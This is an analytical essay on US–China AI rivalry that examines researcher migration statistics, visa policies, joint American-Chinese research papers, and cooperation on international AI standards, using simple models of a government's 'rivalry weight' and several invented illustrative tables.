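Stanford HAI's most widely quoted finding on migration is that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has dropped by 89 per cent since 2017, and by 80 per cent "in the last year alone". The Next Web (2026) made a different claim, that 80 per cent *of the decline* had come in the last year. If the 2017 number is indexed to 100, then by Stanford HAI's figures the index would be 55 in 2024 and 11 in 2025, so the last year accounts for about half of the decline.

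It is less clear what the reported fall measures. The headline refers to people moving to America, but the chart beneath it in Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), the web version of the chapter, shows net talent flow, meaning arrivals minus departures. America's net flow peaked at 324.6 in 2022 and was 26.0 in 2025. These are 12-month averages and appear to be people per month, since the figures for smaller countries are all multiples of one-twelfth. On that reading, America gained a net total of about 3,900 people in the peak year and still gained about 310 in 2025, when 220,520 of the people in Zeki's data lived there.

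Late profile updates probably exaggerate the drop in 2025. Stanford HAI also found that departures from the United States were falling along with arrivals, which would happen if fewer people were moving or if many had not yet reported their moves. The decline largely concerns India, whose net loss shrank as America's net gain did. The report describes the two as near mirror images. The 89 per cent decline is therefore poor evidence about competition with China.

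### High retention with falling arrivals

The number of scholars returning to China has also grown. Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026) cites a Stanford study of 1.2 million scholars in which the number returning rose from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022. The study covers all fields and returns from any country, and it reports the number of returnees, not the share of scholars abroad who returned.

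Returns to China can rise even while most Chinese AI researchers in America stay there. In an invented example, America starts with 10,000 of these researchers. Two per cent of those present at the start of each year go home that year, and arrivals fall every year.

| Year | Researchers at start | Arrivals | Returns to China | Net flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1,500 | 200 | 1,300 |
| 2 | 11,300 | 1,200 | 226 | 974 |
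| 3 | 12,274 | 900 | 245 | 655 |
| 4 | 12,929 | 600 | 259 | 341 |
| 5 | 13,270 | 300 | 265 | 35 |
| 6 | 13,305 | 150 | 266 | −116 |

After six years, about 89 per cent of the original 10,000 are still in America. Arrivals have fallen by 90 per cent and returns have risen by a third, even though no individual has become more likely to leave. By the fifth year, net flow is down 97 per cent but arrivals are down only 80 per cent, so it matters which of the two Stanford HAI's headline refers to.

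The size of the workforce barely changes at first, because few researchers arrive or leave each year compared with the number already there. A government that discourages newcomers may not notice the loss for several years. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told Times Higher Education that the shrinking supply of students may ultimately matter more than the departures.

### American visa policy

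The H-1B is the main visa on which American employers hire skilled foreigners. On 19 September 2025 Trump signed a proclamation requiring employers to pay $100,000 with each new petition. The White House's *H-1B FAQ* (2025) says the purpose is to "curb abuses and protect American workers". ABA Journal's *What's in Trump's proclamation imposing $100K fee for H-1B fee applications?* reports that the proclamation accused employers of replacing Americans with "lower-paid, lower-skilled labor". Neither description applies well to AI researchers, to whom American companies pay extremely high salaries.

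The immigration service explained in October 2025 that the $100,000 H-1B fee applied to, among others, petitions for people outside the United States without a valid H-1B visa (Immigration Policy Tracking Project, *President Trump and USCIS announce $100,000 H-1B fee*). A Chinese student who finishes a doctorate at Stanford and takes a job nearby can generally switch to an H-1B without the employer paying the fee. The fee therefore affects arrivals more than retention. It affects Indians, who receive about seven in ten H-1B approvals, much more than Chinese citizens, who receive about one in eight. Since the fee began only in late September 2025, it can't explain most of the decline that Stanford HAI measured for that year.

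In June 2026, federal judge Leo Sorokin voided the $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas in a case brought by 20 states (CBS News, *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*, 2026). An appeals court refused to suspend the ruling in July (Raymond, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*, 2026). Trump still renewed the order for a year in September, citing national security as well as the economy, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump Extends $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee For Another Year* (2026). The same article mentions a reported 92 per cent fall in registrations by large IT outsourcing companies, the employers that critics of the programme complained about most. *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders* (Anderson, 2026) describes further limits on hiring skilled foreigners.

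The $100,000 fee adds little to what OpenAI or Google spends on a leading researcher, but universities and start-ups would find it much harder to pay. The proclamation allows exceptions, so the administration could have exempted the whole field of AI if it had been thinking about it.

Washington has singled out China in its student visa policy. In May 2020 Trump barred graduate students and researchers linked to institutions that support the Chinese military's use of civilian technology, and Biden kept the ban. In 2025 the second Trump administration began revoking the visas of Chinese students with ties to their government, according to KrASIA. But that August Trump said that America would welcome 600,000 Chinese students, far more than the peak enrolment of 372,000 in 2019. A separate rule limits all international students to four years of study, according to the American Institute of Physics.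 American doctorates usually take longer than that, so the limit creates uncertainty for the students most likely to become AI researchers.

American policy has sometimes encouraged foreign researchers to come. Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI told agencies to make it easier for AI experts to get visas, a year after his administration had restricted chip exports to China. A government with a high rivalry weight would both attract researchers and withhold hardware, but a government that only wanted a strong AI industry would also want the researchers. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

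### Chinese recruitment and travel advice

China introduced the K visa on 1 October 2025 for young foreign graduates in science and technology, who can apply without an employer's invitation. Beijing had announced the visa in August, before Trump's fee, but it looked like a response because it began within two weeks of the fee. Many Chinese internet users complained that the government was inviting foreigners to compete for jobs when young graduates could not find any.

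China launched the Thousand Talents Plan in 2008 to bring back Chinese scientists, and a successor called Qiming has offered signing bonuses of 3 million to 5 million yuan. Business Report's *Is America losing its edge in the global talent race?*, summarising a New York Times article, says China now attracts researchers with competitive salaries, research funding and relocation packages. Chinese companies also recruit researchers. ByteDance, Ant Group and Kuaishou all had booths at the NeurIPS meeting in San Diego in 2025, according to KrASIA, and Tencent hired Yao Shunyu from OpenAI as its chief AI scientist.

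Beijing would want these people even if it did not mind American progress, so the recruitment does not show that its rivalry weight is above any particular level. Neither does its advice to AI leaders in early 2025 not to travel to the United States. Officials reportedly feared that travellers would be detained, as Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's finance chief, was when Canada arrested her in 2018 at America's request. The advice covered visits by a small number of important people, and China lost little by it.

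Beijing's willingness to let students leave may be more informative. Chinese students have long been free to take doctorates in America, although about 90 per cent of those who did so stayed there long term, according to Sheehan and Zhuang. The Soviet Union, by contrast, kept most of its scientists from leaving. If the Chinese government counted every American gain as its own loss, it would have had good reason to stop at least its best AI graduates from going.

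### Why turning researchers away is poor evidence of rivalry

Under the formula for the value of an act, *v* − *s*·*w*, the more a government wants its rival to lose, the more it should want to admit the rival's best researchers. Suppose that when a Chinese researcher settles in America, America gains 3 and China loses 2. Then *v* is 3 and *w* is −2, so admitting the researcher is worth 3 + 2*s* to Washington. That value rises from 3 for a purely self-interested government (*s* = 0) to 5 for a wholly zero-sum one (*s* = 1).

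The government will refuse only if it expects other harms, such as espionage or angry voters, to total more than 3 + 2*s*. If it puts them at 4, it refuses only if *s* is below 0.5. Refusing a researcher therefore sets an upper limit on *s*, while refusing to sell a chip sets a lower one, so it would be wrong to count visa restrictions and chip controls as two signs of the same hostility. The upper limit is of little practical use, since nobody knows how heavily officials weigh the votes.

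Comparing how Washington treats equally good researchers from China and India helps to separate its possible motives. A government seeking relative gains over China should prefer the Chinese researcher, because only recruiting that one weakens its rival. A government that fears espionage should prefer the Indian researcher, and one responding to voters who dislike immigration would probably discourage both. The H-1B fee and the four-year limit apply to both researchers, while the student visa revocations affect the Chinese one. Washington doesn't try harder to attract the Chinese researcher in either case, so immigration politics and fear of espionage explain its choices better than a pursuit of relative gains does.

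Fear of espionage is reasonable, but policymakers have to weigh the possible losses against what Chinese researchers contribute. Sheehan told Nikkei Asia that nobody can know what share of them are spying. He estimated that they do between a quarter and a third of American AI research, and found it very hard to imagine that losses from theft could match that contribution.

### Returnees and the best reply

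Defenders of the zero-sum reading can answer that America may be training its rival's future AI leaders. Yang Zhilin, one of the ten people in the Carnegie study who went back to China, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and founded Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, in 2023. The 80 DeepSeek authors with American affiliations were also the most cited group in the Hoover study, averaging 4,108 citations each. *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest* (Simon, 2026) criticizes the restrictions, which it describes as adopted in the name of zero-sum competition, but accepts that limiting access may weaken China.

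Whether this makes refusal a sensible zero-sum strategy depends on how many students go home and how valuable they are when they do. In the earlier example, America gains 3 and China loses 2 when a student stays. Suppose also that America gains 1 and China gains 6 when a student returns after training. The table shows the expected gains for different probabilities of return.

| Chance of return | America's expected gain | China's expected gain | Value to a US government with *s* = 1 |
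|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 | −1.2 | 4.0 |
| 30% | 2.4 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 70% | 1.6 | 3.6 | −2.0 |

Even a government that saw AI competition as purely zero-sum would admit foreign students as long as fewer than half went home. In the Carnegie sample, a tenth had gone back to China after six years. In the Nikkei Asia report, a doctoral student in Texas guessed that 30 per cent of the AI researchers around them returned, still well under half.

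The reply is stronger if a few returnees matter enormously. At a 10 per cent chance of return, a zero-sum government would refuse only if the average returnee were worth more than 46 to China, or about 15 times what a student who stays is worth to America. Founders like Yang might be worth that much, and a cautious official might think it better to lose nine good researchers than to train one Yang. But officials cannot tell in advance which applicant will found a company, and a refused applicant can still do research elsewhere. Over half of the DeepSeek authors with known careers had never left Chinese institutions, so future founders like Yang could probably get most of their training at home, which reduces what America can deny China by refusing them.

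At most, the argument supports screening students before they arrive and then keeping those who are admitted. It gives no reason to charge $100,000 for an Indian engineer's visa or to make it harder for a Chinese graduate to stay in America.

### Policy changes that would reveal more

If the United States gave Chinese AI researchers a special route to residence while keeping out similar people from other countries, that would be good evidence of a strategy of relative gain. Sheehan has called for the government to make it easier for Chinese citizens with doctorates to work in America. If the government eased the rules for every nationality, the change would show only that it wanted skilled people.

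Limits on leaving would reveal more than limits on entry. The chip rule of October 2022 already requires American citizens and permanent residents to get a licence before helping to make advanced chips in China. If Washington extended that rule to ordinary AI research, the United States would become less attractive to foreign researchers, who might hesitate to take permanent residence. Accepting that loss to deny China their work would imply a substantial *s*, especially if the rule covered harmless fields such as translation as well as military ones.

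It would be significant if Chinese officials extended their travel advice from company leaders to students. Requiring AI graduates to get permission before starting a doctorate in America would affect thousands of families and reduce the supply of foreign-trained returnees whom Chinese companies still recruit. Beijing would have reason to accept those losses if it wanted to weaken American laboratories or simply to keep its graduates. How it treated students bound for Britain or Singapore could show which motive it had, since China would lose those students too but the United States would benefit less.

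## Joint research papers by American and Chinese authors

Chinese researchers who leave American universities for Chinese ones often keep writing papers with their former colleagues. AlShebli, Memon and colleagues found in *China and the US produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* that AI scientists who had moved from the United States to China had American coauthors on 54 per cent of their later papers, compared with 3 per cent for other AI scientists in China. Joint papers therefore depend partly on past migration, as well as on grants, investigations and conference rules, some of which governments control.

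### What a joint paper records

Databases usually count a paper as American-Chinese if its authors list at least one institution in each country, whatever their nationality. So a paper by two Chinese citizens at Stanford does not count, but it would if one of them worked in Shanghai. A single author with posts in both countries can also make a paper joint. According to Scientific American, the number of researchers with such dual affiliations fell by more than 20 per cent between 2019 and 2021. Part of any decline in joint papers may therefore come from researchers giving up a second post while their teams carry on as before.

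The record leaves out collaborations that never started, such as a project that two laboratories plan and then drop because one of them fears an investigation.

### Counts, shares and expected numbers

The magazine WIRED counted joint papers at NeurIPS, the large AI conference that also supplied the talent samples in the previous section. It found 134 among 4,497 papers in 2024 and 141 among 5,290 in 2025 (a total that KrASIA also gives). The count rose by 5 per cent, but the share fell from 2.98 to 2.67 per cent because the conference accepted 18 per cent more papers. Neither change is large enough to mean much. Even if the underlying rate had stayed the same, chance would produce a gap in shares of this size about one time in three.

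Another weakness of shares is that they depend on whose papers go in the denominator. A null model, a randomised version of a network, avoids this by estimating how many joint papers two countries would have if they chose foreign partners at random. In the invented example below, America accounts for a quarter of all countries' collaborations in the earlier year, so about a quarter of China's 200 collaborations, or 50, would be expected to be with America. In the later year America accounts for a fifth, so the expected number is a fifth of China's 1,500, or 300.

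| | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| America's foreign collaborations | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| China's foreign collaborations | 200 | 1,500 |
| Total for all countries | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Joint American-Chinese papers | 60 | 200 |
| Joint papers as a share of America's collaborations | 6% | 10% |
| Joint papers as a share of China's collaborations | 30% | 13% |
| Joint papers expected by chance | 50 | 300 |

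The number of joint papers has more than tripled. China has become a more important partner for America, while America has become less important for China. Joint papers have gone from 20 per cent above the expected number to 33 per cent below it. All of these changes could have happened without any American or Chinese scientist ending a collaboration.

### Growing in number, falling below expectation

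In *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026) made this comparison using 1,992,760 AI papers from OpenAlex, an open database. For each year, they built a network that links two countries if their researchers wrote a paper together, with each link weighted by the number of such papers. They built a second network from citations between countries.

Their null model uses the principle of maximum entropy. It considers all possible networks in which each country has, on average, its real number of partner countries and its real number of collaborations. Among the ways of assigning probabilities to those networks, it picks the most random one, so that the model contains no other assumption about who works with whom. Gallo and colleagues drew 500 random networks for each year and calculated a z-score for each pair of countries:

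*z* = (observed number − expected number) / standard deviation of the random networks

America and China have been the pair of countries with the most joint AI papers since 2008, and the number has grown steadily. But the expected number grew faster, so the actual number fell further below it between 2000 and 2021. Citations between the two countries followed the same pattern.

The z-scores need careful interpretation because, in this model, the standard deviation for a pair of countries with many joint papers is about as large as the expected number. Such a pair would need about three times the expected number to reach a z-score of 2, the threshold Gallo and colleagues use for a significant tie. A pair with no joint papers would score only about −1. This helps to explain why Britain, Germany, France and Italy have no significant ties with each other, although their scientists do collaborate.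 Gallo and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with two methods that allow less random variation, and the American-Chinese divergence appeared in both.

They conclude that the two countries are "holding back" on collaboration. The model cannot establish that, because the expected number also rises when Chinese scientists find new partners elsewhere, as in the invented example. There is good evidence that Chinese scientists did find new partners. In *Network Evolution and National Interests*, Wagner and Cai (2026) found that, across all fields, China had links with about half of all possible partner countries in 2003 and with 91 per cent in 2024. A Chinese laboratory that used to reach German scientists through an American colleague can now contact them directly.

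The divergence began in the 2000s, long before China's AI plan of 2017 or the American investigations of 2018, so AI rivalry between governments can't have started it. The rivalry may have widened the divergence since then, but the collaboration data end in 2021 and show little of that period.

### Countries with ties to one pole or both

Gallo and colleagues describe America and China as two poles, around which other countries arrange themselves. Between 2017 and 2021 America had significant ties with 46 countries across several continents, while China had them with 17, mostly neighbours and old partners such as Vietnam and Pakistan. They then followed the 30 countries with the most AI papers from 2000 to 2021:

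- Britain and Germany moved closer to America and away from China.
- A large group, including Brazil, Russia and Spain, moved closer to China. Five of its members (India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan) also moved away from America.
- France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel moved closer to both.

"Away" here means relative to the expected level of collaboration. Ellis (2025), in *New report shows China dominates in AI research*, reports that China is the strongest AI research collaborator of the United States, Britain and the European Union. British scientists can therefore move away from China in the model while writing more papers with Chinese colleagues than with colleagues from any other country.

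The countries in the third group could be important because they could carry ideas between two hostile camps. But the finding that they moved closer to both America and China depends on the method. When Gallo and colleagues used a different null model, which repeatedly swaps the partners of randomly chosen links, no country moved closer to both. Australia moved towards China in the main analysis, towards both in the second version and towards neither in the third. Gallo and colleagues trust the maximum-entropy model more because nobody knows how many swaps the other method needs to randomise a network properly. They may be right, but it is much less certain that a bridging group exists than that America and China have diverged.

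Taiwan and South Korea rely on American military protection, yet their AI research ties shifted from America towards China. If governments had controlled these ties, the pattern would probably have been different.

### Why studies date the split differently

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) divided the years since 2000 into four phases, using 1.4 million publications from the Web of Science, a commercial database. Western countries led a single network until 2009, and China emerged as a second centre between 2010 and 2016. Collaboration peaked between 2017 and 2021, and what they call "strategic bifurcation" followed from 2022 to 2025. Marina Zhang, the lead author, dates the peak of the American-Chinese partnership to 2019, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026).

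The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University found that joint American-Chinese AI papers rose by about 3 per cent from 2020 to 2021. Japanese government analysts found that joint papers across all fields fell by 5 per cent in the same year, the first fall in 28 years. AI seemed to be an exception to the general decline, although growth in joint AI papers had slowed sharply.

| Study | Material | Years | American-Chinese ties |
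|---|---|---|---|
| Gallo and colleagues | 2.0 million AI papers, OpenAlex | 1990–2021 | More papers, but further below expectation |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1.4 million AI papers, Web of Science | 2000–2025 | Peak in 2019, split from 2022 |
| ETO | AI papers from several databases | 2020–2021 | About 3 per cent more papers |

These results conflict less than they seem to. ETO measured a count over one year, and Gallo and colleagues also found it still rising in 2021. Their data stop before the split that Zhang and colleagues describe. A study that looks for a peak will also put the turning point much later than one that compares ties with an expected level that is itself rising.

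The 2019 peak is harder to reconcile with ETO's figures. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) cites Stanford's 2023 AI Index, in which the number of joint AI papers was still growing in 2021, though at its slowest rate since 2010. Either Zhang was describing a share rather than a count, or the Web of Science contains a different set of papers. The second is probably part of the explanation, because researchers disagree widely about what counts as AI. AlShebli and colleagues found 5.4 million AI papers from 2000 to 2021 in Microsoft's database, nearly three times as many as Gallo and colleagues found over a longer period.

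Leading AI researchers publish mainly at conferences, so the choice of which conferences to count can also change the result. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* covers 106,622 papers from 13 top conferences. Between 2020 and 2024, American-Chinese pairs made up about 12.4 per cent of international collaboration, more than any other pair. At the three machine-learning conferences, which include NeurIPS, the figure was only about 8 per cent, and international collaboration as a whole had fallen steeply. The study attributes this to worsening relations between the two countries but does not test that explanation. It is unclear why politics would affect machine learning so much more than computer vision, which has obvious uses in surveillance.

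### The China Initiative and the NIH investigations

In November 2018 the US Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage that covered universities as well as companies. Prosecutors charged academics, often for failing to disclose Chinese funding, and later dropped many cases. Thorp (2022) argued in *The China Initiative must end* that the programme had produced little or no evidence of scientists passing trade secrets to China. The department ended the programme in February 2022.

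The best causal evidence concerns a related campaign, which began in August 2018 when the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of American medical research, asked universities to look into undisclosed foreign support. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) compares 35,140 American life scientists who had written papers with colleagues in China between 2010 and 2014 with 78,086 whose foreign coauthors were all from other countries. It measures how each group's output changed after 2018 and subtracts one change from the other, a method called difference-in-differences. Anything that affected both groups equally, such as a general fall in citations to recent papers, cancels out.

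Scientists with Chinese coauthors published about 2 per cent fewer medical papers than they otherwise would have, and those papers received about 10 per cent fewer citations. These scientists and the comparison group had followed similar trends before 2018. The gap opened in 2019, before the pandemic, though the pandemic could still have affected the results because China closed its borders for longer than most countries. The gap was wider in fields with more NIH money and more American-Chinese collaboration. Collaborations with other countries did not make up for the loss.

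Jia and colleagues also interviewed 12 scientists, most of whom were reluctant to start or continue projects with Chinese institutions. Some said they felt they had to choose between federal grants and their Chinese colleagues, though no rule required it. By July 2021 the NIH had disclosed cases involving 214 scientists, but the study found effects across a much larger group of 35,140. The government chose to investigate the few hundred, but it is much less clear that it also wanted to frighten the others.

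The study covers the life sciences, so it can't show how many joint AI papers the investigations prevented. In *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked at science and engineering more broadly. They matched 6,926 American scientists who had often written with Chinese colleagues to 13,685 who had worked with other countries. After 2019 the first group received 17.5 per cent less federal funding a year than the second. Many changed their research topics, which reduced the loss for some, but not for scientists of Asian descent or those in the most affected fields. By the end of 2021, 8 per cent of the first group had stopped publishing, compared with 5 per cent of the second.

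Government decisions probably explain some of the loss of federal money, but scientists who fear scrutiny may also stop applying. The funding data do not distinguish between scientists who were refused money and those who did not apply.

### What each country gains from joint papers

AlShebli and colleagues found that AI papers written jointly by American and Chinese scientists receive more citations than papers by either country's scientists without the other. They compared papers with the same publication year, team size and institution of the last author, who usually heads the laboratory. Chinese-led papers with American coauthors had an advantage throughout 2000 to 2021, while American-led papers with Chinese coauthors gained one only in the last few years of that period. The advantage remained when the researchers excluded citations from the authors' own country and when they compared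 papers by the same last author.

None of these checks removes the selection problem, because scientists decide which projects to share. Suppose a laboratory head has ten projects and offers the best two to a partner abroad. Those two would earn 38 citations each without the partner and 40 with the partner, while the other eight earn 20 each. The joint papers would average 20 more citations than the rest, although the partnership added only 2. Comparing papers by the same person doesn't help, since that person chose which projects to share. The Jia study is better evidence of a real benefit, because an outside event disrupted the collaborations and citations then fell.

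AlShebli and colleagues also found that American scientists produced their most cited international papers with Chinese partners, while Chinese scientists did better with Indian, South Korean, Australian, British and Canadian partners than with American ones. America might therefore lose more than China if the two stopped collaborating. If a ban on joint papers made America lose 3 units and China 2, it would be worth −3 + 2*s* to Washington, where *s* is its rivalry weight. Even a wholly zero-sum government (*s* = 1) would value the ban at −1, so it would need another reason to impose it, such as preventing espionage that it expected to harm America by more than 1 unit.

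### The science agreement and the funding rules

The two governments signed a Science and Technology Agreement in 1979, which Lim (2024) describes as their first agreement after they normalised relations. It sets the terms on which government agencies work together, and for decades they renewed it about every five years. The Biden administration extended it for only six months in August 2023 and again in February 2024, then let it lapse that August while talks continued.

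On 13 December 2024 the governments signed an amended version that runs for five years from the lapse. According to the US State Department, it covers only basic research between government agencies, gives no support to critical and emerging technologies, and adds protections for researchers and rules on sharing data. AI is on the American list of these technologies, so the agreement now excludes most AI research. University scientists never needed the agreement to write papers together, so narrowing it probably had little direct effect on joint AI papers. It is still clear evidence for the selective reading, because officials chose to keep cooperating on subjects such as earthquakes and influenza while excluding the technologies they compete over.

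Funding rules became stricter in similar ways. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 told American agencies to deny research grants to participants in foreign talent programmes the law calls "malign". In April 2025 the NIH barred institutions in China and five other countries from its protected databases of human genetic and health information, which are useful for training medical AI. Later that year the House of Representatives added a much broader measure to its annual defence bill. It would have denied federal science funding to researchers who had recently worked with certain Chinese institutions, including as coauthors. Universities objected, and Congress left the measure out of the final law in December 2025.

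That omission is better evidence about *s* than the narrower rules are, because legislators could have adopted a text that would have ended many collaborations. They may only have wanted to spare American universities, but a Congress that counted every Chinese gain as an equal American loss would have been more willing to accept harm to them.

China has discouraged joint work too. In 2020 its science ministry changed how institutions evaluate researchers, giving more credit for papers in Chinese journals and less for those in international ones.

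### The NeurIPS ban that lasted four days

On 23 March 2026 the organisers of NeurIPS published a handbook saying that the conference would not review or publish papers from institutions under American sanctions. The handbook linked to a government database that lists dozens of Chinese organisations, including Huawei and the AI companies SenseTime and Megvii. Chinese institutions had presented more papers than American ones at the previous conference, and the rule drew immediate protests. Four days later the organisers apologised. They said they had meant to refer to a shorter list of terrorists and drug traffickers, and blamed a misunderstanding with their lawyers.

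No American official had asked for the ban, so it is not evidence of how the US government sees the competition. The Chinese response is closer to a state decision. The China Association for Science and Technology, which answers to the Communist Party, withdrew travel funding for the conference and said it would not count NeurIPS 2026 papers as achievements when assessing scientists. It kept to this after the apology. The Wire China also reports that national bodies asked the organisers of Chinese AI conferences how those conferences could become more competitive.

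Chinese scientists lose the most, because they miss the chance to present at one of the field's leading conferences. America loses little, so a government trying to damage American AI would be unlikely to choose this method. Beijing's refusal of Nvidia's H200 chips is a closer parallel, since in both cases officials seem to have feared relying on something Americans could take away without notice.

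The boycott also makes NeurIPS an unreliable measure for 2026. If the number of joint papers falls at this December's conference in Sydney, it may be because Chinese authors sent their work elsewhere, possibly with the same American coauthors.

### How much of the trend governments chose

The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, attributes the decline in joint research mostly to government policy. Its *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling* found that joint research on critical technologies peaked in 2019, and concluded that policies to stop China from exploiting foreign research were working. The timing fits, but the pandemic began a few months after the peak and may also have reduced joint work.

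*The Securitization of Science* (Wagner 2026) attributes the falling share of Chinese papers with foreign coauthors mostly to the growth of purely Chinese research. Between 2018 and 2025, China's annual output in all fields grew from about 604,000 papers to 1.31 million. Papers with foreign coauthors grew more slowly, from about 140,000 to 230,000, so their share fell from 23 to 18 per cent. The share fell in every field, but it fell least in those closest to military use, where a policy aimed at sensitive research should have reduced it most. Computer science, engineering and physics lost between 3 and 6 percentage points, while psychology, nursing and dentistry were among the fields that lost between 8 and 24.

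This is a good argument against reading every falling share as a political withdrawal, but it is weaker evidence that the policies failed. Wagner's figures cover all of China's foreign partners, so a rise in papers with Britons or Singaporeans could hide a fall in papers with Americans. A field that starts with a high share also has further to fall. Li and colleagues found the opposite pattern among individual scientists in America, where those with Chinese ties were most likely to stop publishing in fields such as engineering and computing.

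Wagner suggests that researchers kept collaborating but described their work in safer words. In a sample of computer science papers with Chinese authors, "facial recognition" vanished after 2018 and "jamming" became half as common, though it became nearly five times as common worldwide. But "drone" became seven times as common in the Chinese papers, a much larger increase than in the rest of the world. Authors who wanted to hide military uses would surely have avoided that word too.

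Governments probably caused little of the long divergence that Gallo and colleagues found, since it began well before they tried to limit AI research and continued while joint papers multiplied. They contributed much more to the slowdown after 2018. The NIH results show that official pressure can weaken collaboration within a year or two, and scientists describe the same caution in AI. There were 141 joint papers at NeurIPS in 2025, but Mengye Ren of New York University told The Wire China that there were "very few, if any" collaborations between the two countries. That is an overstatement, but people who believe it are unlikely to start a new collaboration. No study reliably measures the governments' effect, much of which seems to come from scientists avoiding more than the rules forbid.

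Both governments have also allowed a great deal of joint research. American and Chinese researchers wrote more than 46,000 AI papers together in about a decade, some of them on AI safety, according to The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025). If both governments had *s* = 1, at least one of them should have wanted to stop any collaboration that benefited the two countries unequally. Either could have forbidden its public universities to take part, which would have required little administrative work. The American measures came earlier and did more damage, which gives the one-sided reading some support, but they mostly targeted undisclosed funding and sensitive technologies.

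### How long the signal takes to arrive

Wagner and Cai estimate that publications lag behind actual collaboration by two to three years, and sometimes by up to five. Suppose American and Chinese scientists start 100 joint projects a year until 2018 and 50 a year from 2019. Each project leads to one paper, which appears after one year in 30 per cent of cases, after two years in 40 per cent and after three in 30 per cent.

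| Year | New joint projects | Joint papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 100 | 100 |
| 2019 | 50 | 100 |
| 2020 | 50 | 85 |
| 2021 | 50 | 65 |
| 2022 | 50 | 50 |

Collaboration halves in 2019, but the number of joint papers doesn't fall that year, and less than a third of the drop appears in 2020. The decline in 2021 results from a decision made two years earlier, though an observer might blame it on the pandemic or a new president.

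Given these lags, data ending in 2021 mostly describe projects that began by 2019. The split that Zhang and colleagues date to 2022–2025 would reflect choices made between about 2019 and 2023, which included the pandemic, the first chip controls and the last years of the China Initiative. AI conferences publish faster than journals. Authors submit to NeurIPS in May and present in December, so a change in new projects could show up there within a year or two. The effects of the NeurIPS dispute and the 2025 funding rules may not appear in journals until 2028.

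## Joint work on technical standards

American and Chinese engineers also sit on the same committees that write technical standards. A technical standard is a published set of characteristics that people can check a product, process or service against. Bank cards work in cash machines around the world partly because their makers follow ISO/IEC 7810, which sets a card's size, thickness and rounded corners. AI standards cover less tangible things, such as the meaning of technical terms or the steps a company should take to assess the harm its system might do.

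A shared standard saves money for companies that sell in many countries, because they no longer have to find out about, meet and prove compliance with many different rules. But a company has an advantage if its product already fits the standard, because its competitors have to redesign theirs. Klotz (2023), in *Who drives the international standardisation of telecommunication and digitalisation?*, explains that governments have the same incentive on behalf of their industries, especially when national laws make a voluntary standard compulsory. Rivals therefore have reason to want a common standard and to fight over its contents.

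### How a committee writes a standard

The two largest standards organisations are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Each country joins through a single national body. The American member is the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private non-profit, and the Chinese member is the Standardization Administration of China, a government agency. ISO and IEC committees bring together engineers, researchers and sometimes officials, who propose text, argue over it and compromise (Carnegie Endowment, 2023).

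In a large ISO committee, a new project needs the support of two-thirds of the participating countries that vote, and at least five must supply experts. A working group then writes a draft, and the national bodies vote on it. The draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating countries' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against, ignoring abstentions. The AI committee had 49 participating countries in September 2025. If all of them voted and nobody else did, blocking a draft would take 13 votes, so America or China would need 12 allies.

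### The battle of the sexes

Klotz compares standard-setting to the battle of the sexes, a game usually illustrated by a couple who want to spend the evening together but prefer different shows. In the invented version below, America and China each choose between an American and a Chinese design. America's gain comes first in each pair.

| | China adopts the American design | China adopts the Chinese design |
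|---|---|---|
| America adopts the American design | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |
| America adopts the Chinese design | 0, 0 | 2, 4 |

Both countries would rather share one design, even the other's, than use two incompatible ones, but each prefers its own. Once they have settled on one, neither gains by abandoning it alone, so the agreement needs no policing. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side has a reason to cheat.

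Rivalry makes it harder to accept the other side's design. If America has a rivalry weight of *s*, sharing the Chinese design is worth 2 − 4*s* to it, so above *s* = 0.5 America would prefer no common standard. A compromise that brings each country 3 is worth 3(1 − *s*), which is positive at any weight below 1. Committees can produce a similar result by letting each side win some of the arguments. Joint work on standards therefore shows only that the two governments don't both have *s* = 1, and it shows even that only if both expect to benefit from using the results. Knowingly adopting a standard that favours a rival would be much better evidence.

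### The committee on AI

ISO and the IEC set up their joint AI committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, in October 2017, and it first met in Beijing the following April. ANSI, the American national body, runs its secretariat, and its chair, Wael William Diab, also comes from ANSI. Diab worked at the time for Huawei, which the United States put on its Entity List in 2019.

America and China were both among the 22 participating countries in ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 in about 2019, according to the subcommittee. ISO counted 31 participating countries and six published standards in December 2020. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) lists 49 participating countries, 26 observers, 40 published standards and 61 projects under way by September 2025. More than 800 experts were involved.

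The committee's best-known products are a vocabulary of AI terms (ISO/IEC 22989), guidance on managing risk (ISO/IEC 23894) and a standard for how organisations manage their AI systems (ISO/IEC 42001). Thirty-five countries voted on the draft vocabulary, according to ANSI's *Speaking the Same AI Language Starts with Standardization* (2022). ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, covers a company's policies and procedures, and auditors can certify companies that follow it. It does not limit an AI model's capabilities, so Washington and Beijing could both support it while disagreeing about which models are dangerous.

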